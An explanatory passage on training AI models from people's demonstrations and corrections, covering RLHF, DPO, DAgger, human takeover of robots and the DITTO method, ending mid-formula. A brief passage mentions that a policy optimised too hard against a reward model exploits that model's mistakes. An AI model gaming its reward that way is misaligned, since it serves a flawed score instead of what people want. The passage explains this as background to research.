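# Interactive training: shaping AI behaviour through users' examples and corrections

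## What does it mean to train a model by example and correction?

In interactive training, people shape an AI model in rounds. They watch what the model does, give it examples or corrections, and then work with a changed version, which they can respond to again. More commonly, engineers train a model on a large body of data and hand over the result. Interactive training relies mostly on demonstrations and corrections. A demonstration is a person's example of what the model should do in a given situation. A correction is a person's change or objection to something the model did. The people may be ordinary users, specialists such as doctors, or paid contractors who write examples, and a finding about one group may not hold for another.

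### One round of the loop

Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to write an email chasing Tom, a supplier who is late with a delivery. The assistant writes four paragraphs, the first of which says she hopes Tom is well. Ruth can ignore the draft and write the email herself, which is a demonstration. She can complain that the draft is too long, or delete the first paragraph and send the rest, both of which are corrections. Or she can react with a thumbs-down or by picking the better of two drafts. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) also includes in its catalogue of human input signals that software collects without asking, such as clicks and purchases.

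Software then has to turn Ruth's response into training data. It pairs her own email with a request, as an output for the model to reproduce. Her edited draft can be used the same way, but it also provides a preference pair, which is two outputs for the same request with one marked as better. Her thumbs-down only marks one draft as bad, without showing what a good one would look like. A training run then changes the model, and Ruth sees the effect the next time she chases a supplier. If the assistant now leaves out greetings altogether, she can correct that too.

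### How the signal changes the model

Researchers describe the model being trained as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat, whose policy might be to turn the heater on with probability 1 whenever the room is below 70°F. For Ruth's assistant, the situation is her request x, the action is a whole email y, and the policy is written π(y | x). The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of an email is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the weights of an existing model by training it further.

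Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce given example outputs. For each example it minimises

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens the person actually wrote. If Ruth's email opens with "Tom" and the model gave that token a 10% chance, the token adds about 2.3 to the sum. At 50% it would add about 0.7. The training algorithm nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the total. As Lambert points out, the method works token by token towards one particular answer. Training on preferences judges whole responses instead, and it also shows the model what to avoid.

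One common way to use preferences is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, a number that scores an output. Ruth never supplies such numbers; she only picks drafts. So developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. In the standard version the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of being the preferred draft. The assistant writes new drafts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to maximise

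average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to how it behaved before this training. Some constraint like this is necessary because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised too strongly for its scores ends up exploiting its mistakes. Other methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the preference pairs.

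This conversion takes Ruth's choice between two emails on one afternoon and produces a score that applies to any email. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the method conflates costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing with separate histories.

The last term, on-policy data, means feedback on outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning researchers mean this strictly, so Ruth's marks on Monday's drafts are no longer on-policy once Monday night's training changes the weights. People who tune language models on preferences use the term more loosely, for outputs that the same edition of the model produced before tuning began. On-policy data matters because a model's small errors can lead it into situations that no demonstration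 covered.

### Prompt, stored note and weights

Ruth's objection to long emails can stay in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the current request, rather than end up in the weights. She might paste in three of her old emails and ask for another in the same style, a technique known as in-context learning. Because this doesn't change the weights, the lesson is lost once she starts a new conversation without those emails.

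People can get good results by steering a fixed system like this. In *Actionable AI*, Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) gave 22 pairs of non-experts a game in which an AI agent balanced a pole on a moving cart. The players could influence the agent by moving and resizing two circles on the screen, but they weren't told what the circles did. Within half an hour of play, 14 of the pairs performed well. They had learned to handle an agent that wasn't learning from them.

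Unlike an instruction in a single prompt, a stored note lasts beyond the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The assistant's software might save a line such as "Ruth wants short emails to suppliers" and insert it into later prompts. Ruth can read, reword or delete the note. It helps only if the software retrieves it at the right moment and the model follows it. Dix and colleagues think people's free-text explanations could be added to a system's memory in roughly this way, and regard doing it well as an open research problem.

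A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the prompt and needs no retrieval. But Ruth can't look up the lesson about suppliers in the weights, or simply delete it if it turns out to be wrong. It may also affect unrelated requests, including those from other people who use the same model. Only this last kind of change is training in the strict sense, though all three can look the same to Ruth.

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, offers a partial comparison between training a model and putting examples in its prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, so the examples closed less than half of the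 gap. This isn't a clean test of whether a lesson is better kept in the model or in the prompt, since the fine-tuned model had learned from tens of thousands of requests and the prompt held only a handful of examples.

### From paint strokes to chatbots

Training by example and correction is older than chatbots. Around 2000, a specialist who wanted a machine-learning model generally had to go through an engineer. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes biochemists who met with engineers to review a computer's grouping of proteins, objected that two proteins didn't belong together, and waited until the next meeting to see a new grouping.

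Ware and colleagues (2001), in *Interactive machine learning*, let users build classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) themselves with a simple two-dimensional visual display. The users' classifiers were competitive with those of the best algorithms when a few attributes were enough to predict the category, but the algorithms did better when many attributes interacted. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, designed their tool, Crayons, around the cycle of training, viewing and correcting. It let people with no background in the field teach a computer to pick out, say, a hand in a picture. The user painted a few strokes on the hand and the background, saw the computer's attempt at once, and added strokes where it had gone wrong, for instance along the edge of the fingers.

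Amershi and colleagues characterise interactive training systems by their rapid, focused and small updates, which let users see what their last action did. They also report that users learn while training a system. Students who used Wekinator, a program that learns to turn gestures into sounds, began to give clearer examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the program could learn. A professional cellist training it to recognise her bowing discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had thought.

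Later work shifted attention from the learner to the teacher. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Teaching*, compared teaching a model to debugging a program. The teacher repeats a cycle of inspecting, adding knowledge, training and testing. They wanted people without machine-learning expertise to be able to do this, and they took into account that teachers change their minds. Someone labelling web pages about gardening, for example, may accept botanical gardens at first and reject them a hundred pages later. Ramos, Meek and colleagues, in *Interactive machine teaching*, kept the iterative process and built a teaching environment to observe non-experts at work.

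Lambert traces how reinforcement learning researchers came to human feedback by another route. In TAMER, an early system, people scored an agent's actions one after another, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games by having people choose between clips of play. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and it became famous when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way.

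About 40 contractors taught InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate forerunner. They wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 requests and ranked the model's outputs for 33,000. Raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In Crayons, the person who painted the strokes was also the person who wanted the hand picked out, and she saw the effect immediately. With InstructGPT, many of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps indefinitely, but most of their own comparisons were of outputs from models that had had only supervised fine-tuning.

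### Behaviour, preference and intention

When Ruth deletes the paragraph about hoping that Tom is well, the assistant's developers can try to infer the behaviour she wants, the preference behind it, and her intention. The behaviour is this email without that paragraph. The preference might be for short emails, or for emails to suppliers without small talk. The intention is to get a delivery date from Tom without offending him. The deletion shows the behaviour, but it fits several preferences equally well, which is called underspecification, and it hardly reveals the intention.

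Dix and colleagues describe a simple case of the same problem. In a system called Query-by-Browsing, the user ticks the database rows she wants and crosses out those she doesn't, and the computer infers a rule. These marks show which rows she wants but not why. They suggest letting her also mark the column that decided her choice, such as salary, so that the rule has to take account of her reason.

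Copying the behaviour is good enough while the same situation keeps coming back, and a well-chosen preference applies to more situations. But if Ruth has to write to a colleague whose father has just died, an assistant that has learned to cut the kind words from the top of her emails will wrongly cut them here too, even though this matches her past edits. That is why AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend without harmful side effects, is concerned with intention. The philosopher Iason Gabriel also lists instructions, preferences, interests and values as things a system could be aligned with. Intentions themselves can be foolish or harmful to others.

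However, the training methods above don't measure intentions. Ouyang and colleagues set out to make a model act on users' intentions, including implicit ones such as not wanting to be misled, but they acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves. The gardening example also suggests that a teacher's intention may not be settled until she has seen some results. In that case, there is nothing definite for the model to infer from her early examples.

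One response is to ask her. In *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025, first published in 2023), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues observe that people now tell a computer what outcome they want and leave the steps to it. They propose that the user should state the outcome, check how the system has interpreted it, and refine that interpretation until she is reasonably sure it matches her own. They call this specification alignment. If a user asks for a to-do app, for example, a coding assistant might reply with the programming language it will use and the features it will include. The user can check before, during or after the work. Checking afterwards is often fine for a draft, which Ruth can fix, but if the assistant is going to send the email itself, she needs to see its interpretation first.

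Terry and colleagues add two aims. Process alignment gives the user some control over how the system reaches the outcome, and evaluation alignment helps her verify and understand what it produced. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) contrasts this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods, which treat alignment as something developers do to a model. A model can give correct answers that its users cannot check, and a test that scores only the answers will not detect this problem.

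The framework is about using an AI system, not training one, and its support comes mainly from case studies of existing tools. In one, people analysing data in a spreadsheet could read and edit a plain-language version of the code the system had written, and they found this useful for understanding and debugging. This does not show whether a similar check would improve what a model learns, but Ruth's case illustrates how one might work. Before her deletion became training data, the assistant could show her the rule it had inferred, "leave out greetings", and she could reply that the rule applies only to suppliers who are late.

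## Why correct a model's own mistakes instead of only showing it good examples?

Ruth could skip the corrections and give the assistant fifty of her old emails to copy. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, which means recording a person doing a task, then training a policy to predict what the person did in each situation. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is behaviour cloning applied to text. The method is simple, and nobody has to watch the learner.

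Learning only from good examples causes problems in tasks with many steps, because each action affects the situation the learner faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used a person's driving to teach a computer to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. More laps of demonstration didn't reduce how often the kart fell off. The person drove well, so the laps were nearly all alike and didn't teach the learner how to recover from its mistakes. A second test used demonstrations of Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that had access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so when the learner ended up pressed against one, it had no example to follow and often stayed stuck.

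In both games, the learner trained on situations that a good player gets into, but its own weaker play then led it into different ones. Errors compound in this way because even a small one puts the learner in a slightly unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. In principle, a language model has the same problem, since it chooses each word based on the words it has already written, including the bad ones.

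### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It lets the learner make its mistakes and then asks the teacher what she would have done in those situations. For the kart, the procedure runs like this:

1. A person drives a lap, and software records each game image together with her steering.
2. A training run fits a first policy to these records.
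3. That policy drives a lap, badly. The software records the images it meets, and the person supplies the steering she would have chosen for each one.
4. The new pairs join the old ones in a single growing dataset, and training fits the next policy to all of it.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat. At the end the developers keep whichever policy did best in a validation test.

In this simplest version, the person's answers in step 3 never move the kart. Developers can also let them take effect some of the time in the early rounds, so that a very poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that later policies won't encounter. This helped slightly in the Mario game, presumably because the learner spent less time stuck in one place.

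With one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. The gain was smaller when Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help read the next. Cloning, which always trained with the correct previous letter, got 83.6% of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5%. Only a small part of the program's input depended on its earlier guesses, so errors had less chance to compound.

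### What the error bounds say

Ross and colleagues also worked out how bad the compounding can get. Take a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a learner that departs from the teacher's choice with probability e at each step. The cost over and above the teacher's is then at most

- e · T² for behaviour cloning,
- u · e · T, plus a constant, for DAgger.

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right after it. It is small when mistakes are easy to recover from.

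Suppose T = 100, e = 0.001 and u = 2. Each learner then averages 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 departures per run. One departure by the cloned policy can spoil everything that follows, adding a penalty of up to 100, so the bound is 0.1 × 100 = 10. With DAgger, each departure adds at most 2, so the bound is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, leaving out the constant.

The comparison makes DAgger look a little better than it is. The constant doesn't grow with T, but in a task this short it could easily be larger than 0.2. More importantly, the two bounds define e slightly differently. For cloning, it is the error rate in situations the teacher reaches. For DAgger, it is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve across all the situations the successive learners reached, which are more varied and probably harder. If a mistake is so serious that u approaches T, as when a car goes over a cliff, DAgger's advantage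 disappears.

The guarantee for DAgger also requires a teacher who labels every situation visited and a training method with the "no-regret" property, meaning its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to u · T, even with unlimited driving in each round. The kart needed only 15 rounds, far fewer than that, with about 1,000 steps to a lap. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the bounds don't guarantee performance on a finite amount of data under looser conditions.

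More recent theory has narrowed the gap between cloning and DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses, instead of a count of mismatches. They bounded the chance that the learner departs from the teacher at least once in a run, and showed that this chance need not rise with the length of the run. The learner's shortfall relative to the teacher then grows in proportion to T, as it does for DAgger, and no method of online correction can do better without further assumptions. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the cloned policies any worse relative to the expert, which was a trained AI agent.

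This result holds only if the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, one policy serves for every step, and the learner can represent the teacher's policy exactly. People are seldom that consistent, and Foster and colleagues found that growth with T² can be unavoidable when the teacher varies. The third condition clearly failed for Mario, whose teacher had information that the learner lacked, and very likely for the kart, whose learner was a simple linear formula applied to a shrunken image. A learner that cannot copy its teacher perfectly will make mistakes however many demonstrations it gets, so it also has to learn what to do after a mistake. That seems a better argument for corrections than the T² bound alone. Foster and colleagues expect corrections to help in practice, but think current theory is too coarse to explain why.

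### Letting the person take over

In DAgger, a human teacher has to say how she would steer at each moment while the learner controls the car. People steer by feeling how the car responds, but here it responds to them only occasionally or not at all. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people experience this as lag in the controls and start to overcorrect, which spoils the labels. Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car can also be dangerous.

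In the human-gated version, the teacher watches the learner drive and takes over when she judges the situation unsafe. She drives back to safety without interference, then returns control. The software records her actions only while she is driving, adds them to the dataset and retrains the learner. The new training data still comes from situations that the learner's own driving leads to, but only those in which the teacher chooses to step in.

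Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. They compared a cloned policy, a DAgger policy and a human-gated policy, all of which started from 10,000 recorded actions by a human driver. Over five test layouts, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit an obstacle once, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit an obstacle once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They consider the on-road data too limited for firm conclusions, but the human-gated policy also did better in simulation, where it learned faster and more steadily.

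A human-gated teacher gives far fewer labels than DAgger requires, but she has to watch the robot constantly. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out wherever a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly. The method also needs one expert per robot. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) addresses this by having the robot request help automatically when the forces on it differ from those it predicted. An automatic trigger lets one person supervise several robots, but only if it detects the mistakes she would have noticed.

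Selective takeover also departs from the theory, which assumed a label for every situation. When the person does nothing, the software gets no label, and her inaction could mean that she approved, hesitated or missed something. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes MILE, a method that treats her inaction as evidence. MILE assumes that she intervenes when she expects her own action to be enough of an improvement on the robot's to justify the effort. If she could have intervened and didn't, the robot's behaviour was probably acceptable, though this inference depends heavily on whether she was paying attention.

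### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026) compared corrections with further demonstrations on a real robot arm. They first trained a policy on 25 demonstrations of each task, which a person gave by controlling the arm remotely (teleoperation). They then added either 25 more full demonstrations or 25 corrective clips, recorded when the operator took over from the failing policy. They tested each resulting policy 50 times on each task.

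| Task | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | 25 demonstrations and 25 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes into matching containers | 24% | 40% | 64% |
| Fitting a disc over a pole | 54% | 60% | 86% |

The corrections were also quicker to collect. For the cubes, they took about four minutes, while the extra demonstrations took more than twenty. For the disc, the corrections took roughly half as long as the extra demonstrations.

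The separate results for grasping and placing suggest why corrections did better. With the disc, the policy failed mostly at picking it up, even though fitting it onto the pole, with only 2 mm to spare, looks harder. Doubling the demonstrations left grasping success at about 70%, while corrections raised it to 90%. With the cubes, both kinds of extra data produced the same grasping success (78%), but corrections raised placing success from 46% to 86%, while extra demonstrations raised it to only 56%. A person giving full demonstrations spends much of her time on parts the robot can already do, and she may not know which parts those are until she has watched it fail.

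The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the policy with extra demonstrations started training from scratch while the corrected one continued from where it was. How people gave the corrections also mattered. Yan and colleagues built a small "leader" arm that moves along with the robot, so that the operator can take over smoothly. When the corrections came through a keyboard instead, success was 48% on the cubes and 66% on the disc. That is only four and three more successes in fifty than extra demonstrations gave, which could be chance. Even with the leader arm, the operator completed the disc task only about 40% of the time at the default setting, and needed a setting that scaled down hand movements to make corrections worth copying.

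### Situations the learner never reaches

People can only correct what a model has done, and a model that fails at the first stage of a task never reaches the second. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket, starting from human demonstrations. At first it completed an average of 7% of the task. This rose to 51% after one round of corrections and 80% after a second. Each round let the robot reach later stages, where people could correct its next failures, so one round alone would have taught it little about the end of the task.

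Sometimes correcting a model's mistakes doesn't help at all. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports two animal-tracking tasks on which cloned policies scored 0%. After DAgger, with a program as the teacher, they still scored 0%, and the learner didn't place a single marker in 60 test runs. The paper concludes that the policies failed because the tasks were too hard for the model, not because of compounding errors. That is plausible, though a learner that never places a marker also gives its teacher few useful situations to label.

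Teachers can partly avoid this by choosing where the learner starts, or by stating a rule that covers situations nobody has demonstrated. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) asked 34 people, most of them with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a program to drive in a simulated racing game. Everyone could give demonstrations, watch the result, place the car anywhere on the track and add more demonstrations where it struggled. Half of them could also type instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned these instructions into a small program that specified which features of the road should affect steering and speed, and the demonstrations then set the program's numerical values. The other group's demonstrations trained an ordinary neural network.

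On the track used for teaching, the two groups' policies drove about equally fast, with average speed scores of 51.5 and 49.6, but the group with instructions had used 44% less demonstration data. Its policies also did better in conditions that differed from the training, scoring about 8 points higher both on ten new tracks and from awkward starting positions, and 11 points higher when the researchers added random noise to the controls. By comparison, a participant had to score 42 to pass a practice lap. These estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the new tracks runs from about 2 to 14 points.

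Both groups could correct their learners, so the study shows what instructions add to interactive teaching and doesn't test correction against demonstration. Some of the benefit may also come from the language model's own knowledge of driving. That knowledge can't explain all of it, because a program the model wrote without any instructions did worse when trained on the same people's demonstrations. The participants couldn't foresee the advantage, and the two groups gave similar ratings when asked how their policy would do on unfamiliar tracks. They had watched it on only one track, so they could easily have stopped teaching too soon.

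Zhu and colleagues also note that the instructions only help to interpret the demonstrations and can't override them. If someone says "go fast" while driving slowly, the program treats her slow speed as fast.

### When the correction is wrong

The DAgger bound compares the learner with its teacher, so a poor teacher produces a poor learner even when everything works. The bound also depends on how well the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes, because u is defined as if the teacher takes over after one. Taking over from a robot halfway through a failed grasp may be harder than doing the task correctly from the start.

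In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of people's demonstrations and corrections. Eight people, all familiar with teleoperation, supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and each human action was compared with the best available one, as judged by a separately trained reference policy. After an action from a demonstration, the robot needed on average 1.9 times as many steps to finish as it would have after the best action. After an action from a correction, it needed 3.2 times as many, and 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than before. The participants mostly stepped in late, once progress had stalled. In simulations with flawless correctors, human-gated DAgger, in which the person decides when to take over, performed about as well as the other methods, but its results got worse as the quality of the corrections fell.

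Corrections from beginners can make a robot worse at its task. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers and 14 novices corrected robots that were scooping almonds or putting a can in a cupboard. Human-gated training on the novices' corrections reduced full success at scooping to 0%, and with the researchers' own corrections the figure was only 15%. Blending each human command with the action the robot would have taken itself raised the researchers' figure to 50%. It also made the novices' data useful, though the gains were smaller.

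Teegavarapu and colleagues propose treating corrections as hints. Their method adds a small reward for the actions a person takes during a takeover, so that the robot tries them more often. It separately estimates how well those actions work, based only on whether the task succeeds. With one person correcting a two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with direct copying of the corrections never did. The software needs a way to tell whether the task has succeeded, which is feasible for a bottle in a pocket but much harder for whether Ruth's email will offend Tom. Methods for language models therefore have to get their training signal elsewhere. One of them, DITTO, borrows from online imitation learning by comparing a person's few demonstrations with the model's own attempts.

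## How much can a handful of demonstrations teach a language model?

Ordinary fine-tuning tends to need about a thousand examples, but most people won't collect even fifty old emails for an assistant to copy. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO (Demonstration Iterated Task Optimization), which is designed to work with fewer than ten examples. Like DAgger, it trains on the learner's own attempts, but nobody has to label them because DITTO assumes that the user's example is better than anything the model writes for the same request.

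### From seven texts to thousands of pairs

Suppose Ruth supplies seven emails, each with the request it answers. With the settings that Shaikh and colleagues used, training goes like this:

1. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on the seven emails produces a first version of the model. It stops early, before the model memorises them.
2. The current version writes ten emails for each of the seven requests.
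3. Software builds preference pairs. In 70% of them, Ruth's email beats one by the current version. In 20%, her email beats one by an earlier version. In the other 10%, a later version's email beats an earlier version's.
4. Ten training steps on these pairs produce the next version, and steps 2 to 4 repeat, for four rounds in all.

Each round yields 7 × 10 = 70 new pairs in which Ruth's email wins, so four rounds yield 280. There are far more pairs between versions, because each of a later version's ten emails can be paired with each of an earlier version's ten. That makes 100 pairs per request for every two versions, or 4,200 in all, though training uses only a sample of them.

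These pairs add information about the model, though not about Ruth, who still wrote only seven emails. If the model keeps opening with a paragraph of pleasantries that Ruth never writes, the pleasantries appear repeatedly in the losing texts, and training makes them less likely. It also helps to generate new losing texts during training, because the model's habits change as it learns. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the losing texts at the start, DITTO's win rate in one test fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

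Ranking later versions of the model above earlier ones is less well justified, because it assumes that the model improves every round, which isn't guaranteed. In tests, performance dipped slightly in the second round before recovering. The method doesn't depend much on this ranking, however, since its win rate was still 68.1% without the pairs that compare versions.

### Direct preference optimisation

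To train on the pairs, DITTO normally uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that adjust the policy without a separate reward model. For a request x, a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, which in DITTO is the version from step 1. Each inner log-ratio is positive if training has made that text more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. The difference between the two log-ratios measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred text and away from the rejected one. β scales that difference, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the result into the model's implied probability that the user prefers y⁺. The loss is small when that probability is close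 to 1.

In an invented example, Ruth's email has a log-ratio of +2 and the model's own attempt has −1. The model being trained is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce her email, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the attempt. The difference between the log-ratios is 2 − (−1) = 3. Multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives 0.3, so the implied probability, σ(0.3), is about 0.57 and the loss is about 0.55. Before DPO began, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.69. Training continues to widen the gap, but more weakly as the implied probability rises.

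The formula comes from the objective that reinforcement learning uses, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the policy that maximises this objective for a reward r has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β times the log-ratio, plus β log Z(x). Both texts in a pair answer the same request, so the Z term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers one text, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of a reward model's scores.

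Only the gap between the log-ratios affects the loss. Values of −1 and −4 would also give 0.55, even though the −1 would mean Ruth's own email had become less likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced this method, left open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar inputs compared with an explicit reward model. That matters for DITTO because almost any request will be unlike the seven Ruth supplied.

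### Imitating authors and writing people's emails

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on existing texts by 20 people: ten students writing about controversial topics and ten journalists writing news. For each author, they trained a copy of Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, on seven texts and kept others for testing. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with a real one by the author and picked the generated text that seemed more like the author's.

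DITTO won roughly three-quarters of its comparisons. It beat supervised fine-tuning on the same texts by an average of 11 percentage points, and SPIN by 20. SPIN is a self-play method that also trains a model to prefer human texts to its own, but it was designed for thousands of examples and replaces its reference model every round. When DITTO's reference model was updated in the same way, its win rate dropped from 70.1% to 45.8%. Few-shot prompting with the seven texts trailed DITTO by 33 points with Mistral and by 18 with the much stronger GPT-4. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats the paper's headline gain of 19 points, but that is an average over strong and weak competitors, and supervised fine-tuning was one of the strong ones.

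The judge was decent but not perfect. Given two students' texts on the same topic, GPT-4 identified the right author 82% of the time.

For the second evaluation, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter to judge the results themselves. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They wrote two emails for each of two tasks, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they liked, which gave DITTO four demonstrations per person. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from five methods, with none of their own emails included.

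In Shaikh and colleagues' ICLR 2025 results, DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and the next best method won 55.5%. In their earlier preprint, DITTO won 72.1%, supervised fine-tuning won 60.1%, and GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt won 48.1%. GPT-4 won 44.2% with a prompt that the participant had written and refined, and 25.0% with only the request. People apparently found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it. But the sample was small. Sixteen people judged two tasks each, and any two methods were compared only 32 times in the final results, so DITTO's lead over supervised fine-tuning is much less certain than its lead over GPT-4 with only the request.

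### Why so few texts can be enough

One of the researchers also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference judgements by writing four demonstrations for DITTO and separately marking the better text in 500 pairs of Mistral's outputs. DPO on those 500 judgements brought the model no closer to DITTO's performance. If neither draft in a pair resembles the user's writing, choosing the better one provides little information about what the user would have written. Generating the pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped, but matching DITTO still took more than 500 judgements. The exact number is unreliable because the comparison used one person and 20 test pairs.

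The first few demonstrations also produce most of the improvement. Compared with training on a single text, training on two improved the win rate by 5% and training on three by 11.9%, but training on seven improved it by only 15.4%. DITTO's advantage over few-shot prompting tended to be larger when an author's texts resembled one another, though the correlation was moderate (0.42).

All this depends on what the model can already do. Shaikh and colleagues tried prompting and fine-tuning a version of Mistral that had never learned to follow instructions, and it won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO. They concluded that a handful of texts can't teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person. Seven emails can move a model towards Ruth's style only if it already writes competently.

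The change also affects tasks other than writing. Training a model with DITTO on one student's texts lowered its success rate on a set of programming problems from 31% to 13%. The researchers restored the original rate by using the general model to select which requests go to the student's version. This is possible because DITTO stores its changes in a small, removable add-on to the weights.

### Prompting newer models

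DITTO's advantage over few-shot prompting has not held up with better models. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) repeated the author test with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Cho had also worked on DITTO, and the team's own method, TICL, keeps DITTO's trial and error but moves it into the prompt. The model attempts a task, compares the attempt with the user's text and explains the differences. Failed attempts and explanations stay in the prompt as guidance.

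The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, first against a DITTO-trained Mistral 7B and then against the author's real text.

| Method | Against DITTO: students | Against DITTO: journalists | Against the author: students | Against the author: journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO, Mistral 7B | – | – | 25% | 10% |
| Few-shot, GPT-4o | 42.5% | 76.5% | 21% | 25.5% |
| Few-shot, Claude 3 Sonnet | 74% | 86.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
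| TICL, GPT-4o | 53% | 82.5% | 31% | 28% |
| TICL, Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.5% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 57% |

Plain few-shot prompting beat DITTO in three of the four cases. Cho and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen some of the journalists' articles in its original training, which may have inflated its results on them. They also chose the writers whose style their judge, GPT-4o, could recognise most reliably, so results might differ for writers with a less distinctive style.

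This leaves open whether training or prompting is better for a given model, because Cho and colleagues compared prompts for large commercial models with training for a small one. DITTO had easily beaten few-shot prompting on Mistral, the small model. TICL worked poorly on Mistral and on GPT-4o mini, which kept writing in the style of the attempts marked as bad. A fair test would apply both approaches to the same strong model. If Ruth can use a strong model, putting her emails in the prompt will probably work better than training a small model on them.

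Adding more examples to the prompt may not help much. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to 20 excerpts per author and found that style imitation peaked at five. Training can make use of far more text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on whole books by 30 living authors and reports expert-level writing, but this took on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting. Few users have written that much, so the result doesn't show what training on seven emails can do.

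### Can the model outdo its demonstrator?

Shaikh and colleagues say they can prove that DITTO can exceed the performance of the person who wrote the demonstrations. Their lemma gives a condition under which the trained model π̂ is certain to earn a higher average reward than the demonstrations do:

J(π*) − R > β · D(π̂, π*) − β · D(π̂, π_ref).

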